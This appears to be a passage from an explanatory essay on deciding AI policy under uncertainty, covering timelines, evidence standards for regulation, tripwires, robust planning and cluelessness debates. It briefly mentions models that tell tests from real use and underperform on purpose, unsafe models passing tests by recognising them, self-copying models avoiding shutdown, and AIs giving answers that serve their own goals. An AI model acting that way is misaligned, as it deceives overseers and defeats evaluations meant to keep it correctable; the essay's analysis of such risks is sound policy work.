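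Some AI decisions are hard to reverse. A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them. Services in health care, finance and education already rely on a small number of models, so repairing a fault in one model can disrupt many services at once. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), policymakers' early choices can have lasting effects on a technology, as they did with the internet. But control doesn't always become harder with time. In his March 2026 essay *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord expects that by 2035 voters and politicians may accept very different AI regulation, partly because unemployment may have risen.

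Ord had earlier given researchers a reason to wait. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he wrote that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may find that another danger mattered more, that policy mattered more than engineering, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done early is worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

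Other work is worth more if people do it early, perhaps ten times as much in Ord's view. This includes correcting a movement's priorities, training people and recruiting others. Some research also has to start early because each step depends on the one before, though he was unsure how many years this requires.

In 2014 Ord was relying on surveys that put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. Shorter timelines make slow projects riskier. In *Broad Timelines* he reads Kokotajlo's forecast as a 28 percent chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term and a 35 percent chance that it arrives during the next. A new research field that produces results only after January 2033 would then have a 63 percent chance of being too late. To be the better choice, it would need to do about 2.7 times as much good, if it were in time, as a project that produces results at once.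 Ord thinks slow projects can do far better than that. In 2009 he co-founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income to charity, and he says its more than 10,000 members have had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But he chose this example knowing that it had succeeded, so it is weak evidence about the average new organisation.

### How much evidence should a law need?

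In September 2024, 17 researchers, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford, argued in *A Path for Science and Evidence based AI Policy* that "highly committal" policy should meet a high standard of evidence. They warned that major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. Around the same time, Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at future dangers from advanced AI, and said policy must rest on empirical evidence and science.

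Casper and colleagues reply that demanding too much evidence can stop people from ever getting it. They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can justify postponing a ban, but think it is a reason to introduce a reporting rule now. They propose 15 process measures, including registering advanced models, outside risk assessments, whistleblower protections and reports of serious incidents. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of these and the United States one.

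Casper and colleagues also point out that industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain and fossil fuels paid for doubtful science and called for more research. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress that it should take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". These cases show that companies can abuse calls for evidence, but not how often such calls are justified, because Casper and colleagues chose cases in which the danger was real.

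Casper and colleagues also report that five of the 17 researchers had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, and that the 2024 statement did not disclose these ties. A note added in October 2024 says that several authors had unlisted affiliations, without naming the companies. The ties are a reason to check the argument carefully, but they don't make it wrong.

The two sides are closer than the dispute implies, since the 2024 statement set a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy. In 2025 many of the same researchers wrote in *Science* that policy should also help produce evidence. Their paper, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025), suggests that governments look for ways to get evidence sooner when experts disagree about a risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also counts modelling, simulations and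 adversarial testing as evidence, so a government need not wait for someone to be hurt.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about how burdensome process rules are. Casper and colleagues say the burden is light because leading developers have already promised to do much of this work. That argument is weaker for smaller companies that have made no such promise. Critics also fear that the reports will lead to stricter laws later. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is a proper use of evidence.

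In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (American Enterprise Institute, 2024), Bronwyn Howell doubts that regulators can get the evidence they need in advance. She argues that rules cannot prevent harms nobody can foresee and that some harm is inevitable while society learns, so she favours compensation and insurance. These could work for bad medical advice or a failed trading system if courts can trace the damage to someone, but not for a catastrophe that leaves nobody to compensate.

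### When waiting pays

Suppose *p* is the chance that the answer arrives before the decision deadline, *V* is the value of the information and *C* is the cost of the delay. Waiting is worthwhile if

$$pV - C > 0$$

If *V* is 3, as it was for measuring the size of the effect in the earlier invented example, and *p* is one half, waiting has an expected gain of 1.5. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if the delay loses 1 but not if it loses 2. For waiting to be worthwhile at a loss of 2, the answer would need a 67 percent chance of arriving in time.

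A rule that makes companies report what they know can therefore be useful even if it forbids nothing. If it raises *p* from 50 to 80 percent, the expected gain becomes 2.4, and waiting is worthwhile even if the delay loses 2. If *p* is close to zero, waiting is rarely worthwhile. Ord thinks this is true of AI timelines, because the uncertainty probably won't be resolved until the changes are happening, when only the crudest responses will be left. A company also has no reason to wait for the results of a trial of novices if it will add safeguards whatever the trial finds.

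The rule assumes that the same options will still be available after the delay, which Collingridge gives reasons to doubt. It also assumes that nobody else acts in the meantime, and that the people deciding agree on *p*, *V* and *C*. If they think *p* is between 30 and 80 percent and *C* is 1.5, the result could be anywhere from −0.6 to +0.9, and they cannot use the rule to decide whether to wait.

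The cost *C* has to be an average over everything that might happen during the delay, weighted by probability. If waiting has a 10 percent chance of costing 20 and a 90 percent chance of costing nothing, *C* is 2. Someone who considers only the most likely case will set *C* to zero and will sometimes wait when they shouldn't.

The rule also treats the choice as final. In the example, the answer was worth 3 because it had a 50 percent chance of avoiding a loss of 6. Suppose instead that the decision-maker acts at once and can undo the action at a loss of 2 if the answer turns out badly. The answer then has a 50 percent chance of saving 4, so it is worth 2, and with a one-half chance of arriving it adds 1. Waiting adds only 0.5, which is a one-half chance of gaining 3, minus the 1 lost by waiting. It is therefore better to act now and be ready to reverse.

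A decision-maker who applies the rule afresh every month can also end up waiting for years. Suppose the answer is worth 3, the decision-maker loses 0.25 for each month of delay, and researchers say there is a one-in-six chance that the answer will arrive that month. Waiting another month looks worthwhile, because a sixth of 3 is 0.5. But after a year without an answer, the losses add up to 3, the full value of the answer. If the researchers' estimate had been right, there would have been only an 11 percent chance of a year without an answer, so by then the decision-maker should doubt the estimate.

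### If-then commitments

When waiting isn't worthwhile, one option is to decide now what to do if particular evidence appears. This is called an if-then commitment, and the evidence that triggers it is called a tripwire. An article in Transformer describes such a commitment for a model that could give dangerous advice. The company could release the model only if even determined users would reliably fail to get the advice, and it would have to protect the weights well enough to make theft by terrorists highly unlikely.

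People who disagree about the danger can agree to such a rule because they expect different costs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the median sceptic gave METR a 1 percent chance of finding that models can copy themselves and avoid shutdown, and the median concerned participant gave it 25 percent. If that finding triggered restrictions costing 100, the expected cost would be 1 for the sceptic and 25 for the concerned participant, who would probably think the restrictions worth it if METR did make the finding.

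The main objection is that the tripwire may not go off. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed on tests in experiments. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These frameworks differ in the risks they cover and the responses they require when a model reaches a threshold, and there is little evidence about how well they work.

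The tripwire also has to be well below the dangerous level. If a company needs six months to build safeguards and time horizons double every four months, horizons grow 2.8-fold in that time. If models became dangerous at a horizon of 32 hours, the tripwire would have to be at about 11 hours.

### Robust and adaptive plans

Robust decision making is a method for choosing a plan when people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts test each plan against many possible futures, look for those where it fails, and revise it until it does reasonably well in most of them. They often measure a plan's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best plan for that future. The table uses invented numbers for a government that doesn't know whether AGI will arrive around 2030 or 2050.

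| Plan | Result if AGI arrives in 2030 | Result if it arrives in 2050 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start an emergency programme now | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| Carry on as usual | −10 | 6 | 20 |
| Set up a small testing institute and expand it if warning signs appear | 6 | 4 | 4 |

The institute has the smallest worst-case regret, although it isn't the best plan in either future. It is also an adaptive plan, because the government decides in advance which signs, such as AI that completes long software projects alone, would lead it to expand the institute.

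The main objection is that a plan can limit regret and still do less good on average. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a podcast interview, lists minimising regret instead of maximising impact as a mistake. In the table, the emergency programme has the higher average if the chance of AGI by 2030 is above one half. At 70 percent, the programme averages 7 and the institute 5.4. The institute therefore suits a government whose advisers can't agree whether the chance is above or below one half, but not one that is confident it is above.

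Ord wants governments to hedge against early AGI by giving it somewhat more attention than its probability alone would justify, because people would be least prepared if it came soon. He worries that specialists in AI risk may already be betting on early arrival rather than hedging against it.

Adaptive plans also need someone with the power to revise them. If every change to an institute's budget needs a new law, the government may see the warning signs and still expand the institute years too late.

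### Buying time

A decision-maker can also try to postpone the deadline, as Anthropic did when it delayed training its next model. Extra time helps if a study is slow or if models change before researchers finish testing them. It helps much less if the evidence can come only from more capable models, because delaying the models delays the evidence too.

If six more months would raise the chance of getting an answer before the decision from 50 to 70 percent, and the answer is worth 3 units, the better chance of an answer makes the extra time worth 0.6 units. The extra time may also allow more safety work. A government should check whether paying for a larger study would give the same improvement.

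The main objection is that the delay harms others. Rivals may catch up, and patients may die before AI produces a treatment that would have saved them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives most weight to the patients.

### Leaving questions to later researchers

Some questions can wait for people with better tools. Ord's 2014 essay implies that today's researchers should leave much specific work to their successors and meanwhile build up money, influence and trained people, which will be useful whichever problems turn out to be important.

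The successors may include AI systems. For example, a funder who cannot tell whether a human future would be better than an AI one could try to prevent irreversible mistakes now and leave the comparison to far more capable AI. A question of value, such as how much weight to give possible people, might also wait, provided nobody launches a system in the meantime that settles it in practice.

The main objection to asking an AI is that people may be unable to tell whether its answer is right. METR found in November 2026 that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Better models may overcome this weakness, but no program can check an answer about the value of the far future. An AI with goals of its own might also give whatever answer serves those goals. People also need to know how to build the AI safely before they can ask it anything.

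## Does answering the resolvable questions help with the others?

Researchers can measure how fast AI's time horizons grow and how far Chinese companies trail American ones. They cannot yet tell whether a slowdown would do good, and may never be able to tell whether safety work is good for the far future. One reason to fund research on the measurable questions is that the answers might help with the others.

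Answering the resolvable questions could help with the others in four ways. An answer can rule out options, so that the choice no longer depends on the hard question. It can set an upper limit on how much the hard question could matter. It can supply a near-term target that tracks the distant one, as a driving test is meant to track safe driving in later years. And it can build the ability to answer harder questions later, for example by training people or producing better tests.

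### What knowing the size can settle

In the earlier invented example, an action is worth *S* × *M* minus a cost of 10. Researchers can measure the size *M*, which is 100 or 20 with equal probability, but nobody knows how to learn the sign *S*. The chance that *S* is positive was exactly 0.6. Suppose instead that it could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and that the decision-maker follows the maximality rule from Mogensen, so acting is better than doing nothing only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. If *p* is the chance that *S* is positive, acting is worth

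$$(2p-1)\,M - 10$$

Before anyone measures *M*, its average is 60 and acting is worth between −22 and 2, so neither option is better at every probability in the range. If *M* turns out to be 20, acting is worth between −14 and −6, so doing nothing is better throughout the range and the sign no longer matters. If *M* turns out to be 100, acting is worth between −30 and 10, and the choice is still open.

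| Chance that *S* is positive | Cost | Worth of acting, *M* unknown | If *M* is 20 | If *M* is 100 | Does learning *M* help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 10 | 2 to 14 | −6 to −2 | 10 to 30 | Yes, it settles the choice either way |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 10 | −22 to 2 | −14 to −6 | −30 to 10 | Partly, it settles the choice only if *M* is 20 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 | −12 to 12 | −4 to 4 | −20 to 20 | No |

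In the top row, everyone already agrees that the action is more likely to help than to harm. Without that agreement, measuring *M* can never show that acting is better. If *p* is one half, the possible good and harm cancel, and the action is worth −10 however large the effect is. Measuring *M* can only give a reason not to act, and only if the effect is small compared with the cost.

For the far future, the effect is large. A funder who counts every future being might put *M* at a billion. Acting is then worth between about −200 million and +200 million, and the cost of a grant hardly matters. Learning that *M* is two billion would not make the choice any clearer.

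### Ruling out options and bounding the stakes

The best example of ruling out an option concerns how much weight to give future generations, a question of value. In Jones's second model, as the table showed, people who answer that question very differently would still agree on whether to adopt AI if they knew that the risk of extinction was very low or very high. But nobody can measure that risk directly, and participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected the answer to one of the best near-term questions to remove only about a twentieth of their disagreement about the risk.

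Measuring how far China lags behind helps more with deciding whether to slow down. A government that insists on staying ahead can rule out any halt to its own companies that would last longer than its lead, whatever China decides. The measurement doesn't show whether a shorter delay would make a catastrophe less likely, since that also depends on how careful the rivals are and what the extra months achieve.

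Answering one question can help us decide what to study next, even if it doesn't settle the choice. With *p* between 0.4 and 0.6, learning *S* is worth only 4 to 6 if *M* is 20, because even a good action gains only 10. If *M* is 100, learning *S* is worth between 36 and about 50. A funder who could buy a study of the sign for 20 should therefore measure the size first if that is cheap.

Evidence about medicine could limit the stakes of launching superintelligence in the same way. Bostrom's calculation allows a risk of up to 97 percent if AI extends life expectancy to 1,400 years, but only 33 percent if it adds 20 years. If biologists showed that 20 years was realistic, people who care only about those now alive would have to reject a launch with a 50 percent risk. People who also care about future generations already reject such a launch, so the two groups would agree about it while still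 disagreeing about whose interests count.

### Near-term targets

The size also determines how much evidence about the sign is needed to justify acting. When *M* is 100, acting is worthwhile if the chance that *S* is positive is above 0.55, but when *M* is 20, the chance has to be above 0.75.

Suppose researchers cannot observe *S* but have a test that gives the right sign with a known probability. If *M* is 100, a test that is right about 65 percent of the time is good enough. A positive result raises the lowest probability in the range, 0.4, to just above 0.55, and a negative result lowers the highest, 0.6, to about 0.45, where acting is no longer worthwhile. So a mediocre indicator can settle a choice when the stakes are high, provided that people know how accurate it is.

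The test might be no better than a coin toss if its reliability could be anywhere from 50 to 80 percent. A positive result would then leave the bottom of the probability range at 0.4 and raise the top to 0.86, which doesn't settle the choice.

To find out how reliable a test is, researchers need cases where they can see both the test result and the outcome. They have some for time horizons, which they can compare with how often agents succeed at real work. They have none for takeoff speed, which is part of why the Olympiad medal settled so little.

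Forecasts about the far future cannot be checked in time to help. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's question session, DiGiovanni doubts that skill at forecasting a few years ahead carries over. He counts that skill as weak evidence for people's intuitions about which actions are good, but thinks it is unclear how to weigh it against the chance that those intuitions follow biases instead of the truth, and against the results of explicit models.

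His proposed study of forecasting methods would compare fields with more and fewer past surprises, and could show how quickly reliability falls as surprises become more common. That would narrow the range of reliability estimates for fields like the ones studied, but forecasters would still have to guess how common surprises will be over the next million years.

People who care about the far future treat preventing an AI takeover this century as a near-term target, but they disagree about whether achieving it would serve their long-term goal.

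Near-term targets can also draw effort away from the questions they stand in for. METR's time-horizon tasks come mostly from software, partly because a program can check the work, and METR's staff have found judgement much harder to test. In the original version of the invented example, with the chance fixed at 0.6, learning *S* was worth 28 and learning *M* was worth 3. A study of *S* with a 20 percent chance of success would be worth 5.6, which makes it the better grant. But four out of five such grants would produce nothing, while every study of *M* would produce a publishable number, so a funder who rewards researchers for results will tend to get studies of *M*.

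### Is research a way out of cluelessness?

DiGiovanni argues from unawareness that nobody can now compare actions by their total consequences. Someone who accepts this might still hope that people will be able to do so later, and the obvious plan would be to do research, save money and train people in the meantime.

In *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, Vinding (2026) defends this plan. He recommends researching how to compare actions under unawareness, and building up money and capable people for successors to use as they see fit. As he reads the record, newly discovered considerations have reversed the verdict on specific large projects more often than on learning and saving. He also thinks unawareness favours the plan, since much of the plan's value comes from being able to respond to discoveries nobody has made yet.

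DiGiovanni's main objection is that research and saving have side effects too. DiGiovanni thinks it very plausible that any concrete plan for either has large unintended effects on lock-in events, such as an AI takeover, which fix the long-run course of civilisation. For example, people trained in AI safety might later join companies and speed up AI development. If these side effects are larger than the intended ones, whether the research programme does more good than harm is as uncertain as it is for any other intervention.

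He adds a case in which research succeeds but still isn't better than doing nothing. Suppose further thought would lead you to take a careful action at a critical moment instead of a hurried one.

| Action at the critical moment | Worth under one probability assignment | Worth under another |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried | −10 | +14 |
| Careful | +1 | +5 |

The careful action does good under both assignments, but the hurried action does more good under the second, so the maximality rule gives no reason to prefer thinking to not thinking.

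Vinding takes this as evidence against the rule. His own measure, which compares the midpoints of the two ranges, favours the careful action, but only by 0.07. If the hurried action could be worth +18 instead of +14, the measure would favour it by about the same amount. So the measure ranks the two actions where maximality does not, but in a case this close the ranking depends on a guess about the top of the range. Vinding suggests comparing the best-supported strategy with the one that looks worst, where the gap should be wide enough that such errors would not reverse the ranking. That would show that some choices are worse than others, but a funder choosing between two respectable programmes needs to know more than that.

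*Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will want some of the same means. Learning is useful for almost any aim, so the post asks why impartial altruism should be an exception. DiGiovanni argued that thinking about a question changes what your future self notices, which could lead you to something worse. The post replies that learning can go wrong in any field, and that your future self may be similar enough to your present self for a decision to be justified. Vinding cites long-term studies in which people's core values, including benevolence, stayed fairly stable through adulthood.

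Those studies are good evidence that researchers will still want to do good, but they provide little evidence about side effects, which DiGiovanni's case mostly depends on. The general record of learning is also weaker support than it looks, because it comes from fields in which people eventually see results. For example, a doctor who studies a disease finds out whether patients recover.

*The Learning Trap* (2026), an essay for the cluelessness competition, tries to distinguish these situations by simulation. The person who submitted it disclosed that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 wrote the essay and the code. In the first simulation, a program chooses 500 times among ten interventions, about half of them harmful, and a safe option whose value is zero. After each intervention, it gets a noisy report of the result.

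A program with precise probabilities earned about 661 on average. A second program, which had a range of probabilities and picked at random among the options it could not rank, earned about 670, not a meaningful difference. A third program had the same range but acted only when an intervention looked good at every probability. It never acted in 300 runs, so it learned nothing and earned zero. In a second simulation the programs got no reports, and acting on a best guess did no better than tossing a coin.

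The third simulation is the most relevant to research. A familiar field yields a reward of 1 at each step. An unfamiliar field yields 2 at each step if it is favourable and a single loss of 50 if it isn't, and one visit reveals which it is. Over 500 steps, visiting is better if the chance that the field is favourable is above 9 percent. Someone who puts that chance between 15 and 90 percent should therefore visit, and the maximality rule gives the same result.

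DiGiovanni objects that nobody knows how many steps there will be. Over ten steps, the chance would have to be above 84 percent. If the number of steps could be anything from 10 to 500, a visit is worth between roughly −40 and +445 compared with staying in the familiar field, and the maximality rule no longer favours it. He also points out that a single visit reveals everything in the model, whereas altruists would have to discover every consideration that could reverse the verdict. The simulations therefore make a good case for research that produces feedback within a known time, such as repeated laboratory trials, but a weak one for research on the far future.

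DiGiovanni has a further reply to the program that never acted. He claims that people have no impartial reason to favour any option, including doing nothing, so he is not recommending inaction. This also limits his objection to research. If research is neither better nor worse than the alternatives on impartial grounds, anyone with another reason to do it, such as curiosity, can go ahead.

*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, a reply to DiGiovanni, accepts that such questions are hard. It argues that calling them hopeless is a much stronger claim, since it means nobody could realistically form a reasonable judgement however carefully they investigated, and that it is premature to stop investigating on that basis. Past research gives this some support, since researchers have answered some questions and then made progress on related ones. Notebooks from the 2025 laboratory trial later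 showed why novices failed, and the Forecasting Research Institute's first tournament led to its search for cruxes. Neither brought anyone closer to knowing whether a human future would be better than an AI one.

### When free information does harm

For a person with precise probabilities, free information before a single choice never lowers the expected value of that choice. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument*, another competition essay, notes that this result, Good's theorem, fails for people with imprecise credences.

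It can fail because of dilation, in which new information widens a range of probabilities whatever the information turns out to be. Suppose the chance that *S* is positive is again between 0.4 and 0.6. Somebody tosses a fair coin and hides it, so the chance of heads is exactly one half. An informant who has seen the coin and knows *S* offers to tell you for free whether they match, meaning that the coin shows heads and *S* is positive, or the coin shows tails and *S* is negative.

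If the informant reports a match, the coin shows heads exactly when *S* is positive, so the chance of heads is between 0.4 and 0.6. If the informant reports no match, the coin shows heads exactly when *S* is negative, and the chance of heads is again between 0.4 and 0.6. You know before asking that either report will replace a precise probability with a range.

Hearing the report can cost you money. Suppose you can pay 45 for a bet that pays 100 if the coin shows heads. Before the report, the bet's expected profit is 50 − 45 = 5. After either report, the expected profit ranges from −5 to 15, so the maximality rule allows you to refuse the bet. If you expect to refuse it, you should avoid the informant, and you would even pay up to 5 not to hear the report.

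Precise probabilities remove the problem. If the chance that *S* is positive is exactly 0.6, you should take the bet after a match, when it is worth 15, and refuse it after no match, when it is worth −5. The report then raises the average value from 5 to 7.5. If the chance is 0.4, you should do the reverse, and you also gain 2.5. But if you pick 0.6 without a reason, you may take the bet when you should refuse it and refuse it when you should take it.

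A person with imprecise credences can also avoid the loss by deciding beforehand to take the bet whatever the informant reports. That plan is worth 5 at every probability in the range. So dilation is a reason to decide what to do before the evidence arrives, as companies try to do with if-then commitments, but only a weak reason to avoid the evidence.

*A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* uses a similar idea to defend research. It compares choosing *A* now with learning first and then choosing from a set that still contains *A*. The essay argues that people who learn first will never judge their choice worse than *A*, because they could have chosen *A*. The coin example shows a gap in this argument. After the report, neither taking the bet nor refusing it ranks highest, so a person may drop the better plan without judging it worse. The argument works if people stick with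 *A* unless something else is better at every probability.

The essay sets two further conditions, that learning must not remove any options and must not have large consequences of its own. Time spent learning can remove options when rivals are racing, and DiGiovanni's worry about side effects is, in effect, that research programmes break the second condition. A funder could meet both more easily by paying for a small study that ends before the decision than by building a new field.

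In AI research, new information is seldom as perverse as the informant's report, but it can be unclear which way it should move an estimate. DiGiovanni calls this an "update of ambiguous direction". For example, the Forecasting Research Institute's participants were split on whether explosive economic growth would indicate more risk or less.

People can be better informed even when their range of estimates widens. Suppose engineers agree that a new model has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and that a safe model always passes a certain test. An unsafe model might recognise the test and pass it, with a probability anywhere from 10 to 90 percent. If the model passes, the chance that it is safe is somewhere from 53 to 91 percent. The engineers no longer have a precise estimate, but they have learned that the model is more likely to be safe than they thought. If it had failed, they would know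 that it was unsafe.

### Setting the hard question aside

Resolvable questions would matter more if people could leave the others out of the decision altogether. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) develops this idea as a rule for altruists, who would set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide on the rest. Under this rule, a donor who cannot tell whether mosquito nets help or harm people in the distant future would still buy them, because the nets save children now. Knowing that the nets save children does not resolve the question about the distant future, but it settles the decision because the donor has set that question aside.

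Kollin and colleagues propose two versions. In the bottom-up version, a donor asks whether acting is better for each person separately, leaves out everyone for whom the answer is unclear, and adds up the effects on the others. In the top-down version, a donor looks for the largest groups of people for whom the combined effect is clear. The two versions can give different answers. The numbers in the table are invented effects of acting, and the chance of each future could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent.

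| | In one future | In the other | Is acting better? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | −1 | No |
| Ben | +5 | −3 | Unclear |
| Cleo | −2 | +6 | Unclear |
| All three together | +2 | +2 | Yes |

The top-down version recommends acting, because the combined effect on all three is clearly good. The bottom-up version leaves out Ben and Cleo and, for Ana's sake, recommends against acting, even though acting would make the total higher in both futures. Kollin and colleagues say this violates statewise dominance, the principle that one should not choose an option that does worse whatever happens.

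*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026, a pseudonym) defends the bottom-up version and shared second prize in the competition. In DiGiovanni's account, which Aldred and Tremlett include, the defence is that moral reasons come from individuals. Ana has a definite complaint against the action, and nobody has a definite complaint against refraining from it. DiGiovanni said this moved him towards the bottom-up version.

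Both versions can rank options in a circle, with *A* above *B*, *B* above *C* and *C* above *A*. Someone with such rankings might trade in a circle and end up with less than they started with. Kollin and colleagues argue that extending bracketing to sequences of choices avoids this.

A more practical difficulty is deciding which effects to set aside. A donation changes who will be born. Some people in the distant future will exist only if the donation backfired, so it may be clearly bad for them, and others will exist only if it went well. These clear verdicts stay in the calculation, and the donor is again clueless about how to add them up. Mogensen, another of the judges, raised a related doubt about how to identify a person across futures. Setting aside periods of time instead of people may avoid this, and DiGiovanni is somewhat sympathetic to that version. But he doubts that a verdict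 reached by bracketing deserves as much weight as one that counts every consequence, since the donor still cares about the effects they set aside.

Bracketing would probably lead the funders in the earlier cases to move money to causes with near-term benefits, as Kollin and colleagues conclude. A comment under Clifton's post on the theory, *Bracketing cluelessness*, suggests that AI risk work would then have trouble competing with the best animal welfare projects. The case for AI safety would rest on the people and animals it protects in the next few decades, who would still be numerous if the danger is anywhere near what the concerned forecasters think.

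Bracketing also leaves some questions that research cannot answer. The same comment warns that people can be unaware of important near-term consequences too. A funder who set aside everything after 2100 would no longer need to compare human and AI civilisations, but would still need to know whether control research makes a takeover less likely, or more likely by making companies complacent. Researchers can at least look for complacency now, for example by checking whether companies that adopt control methods cut their other safeguards.
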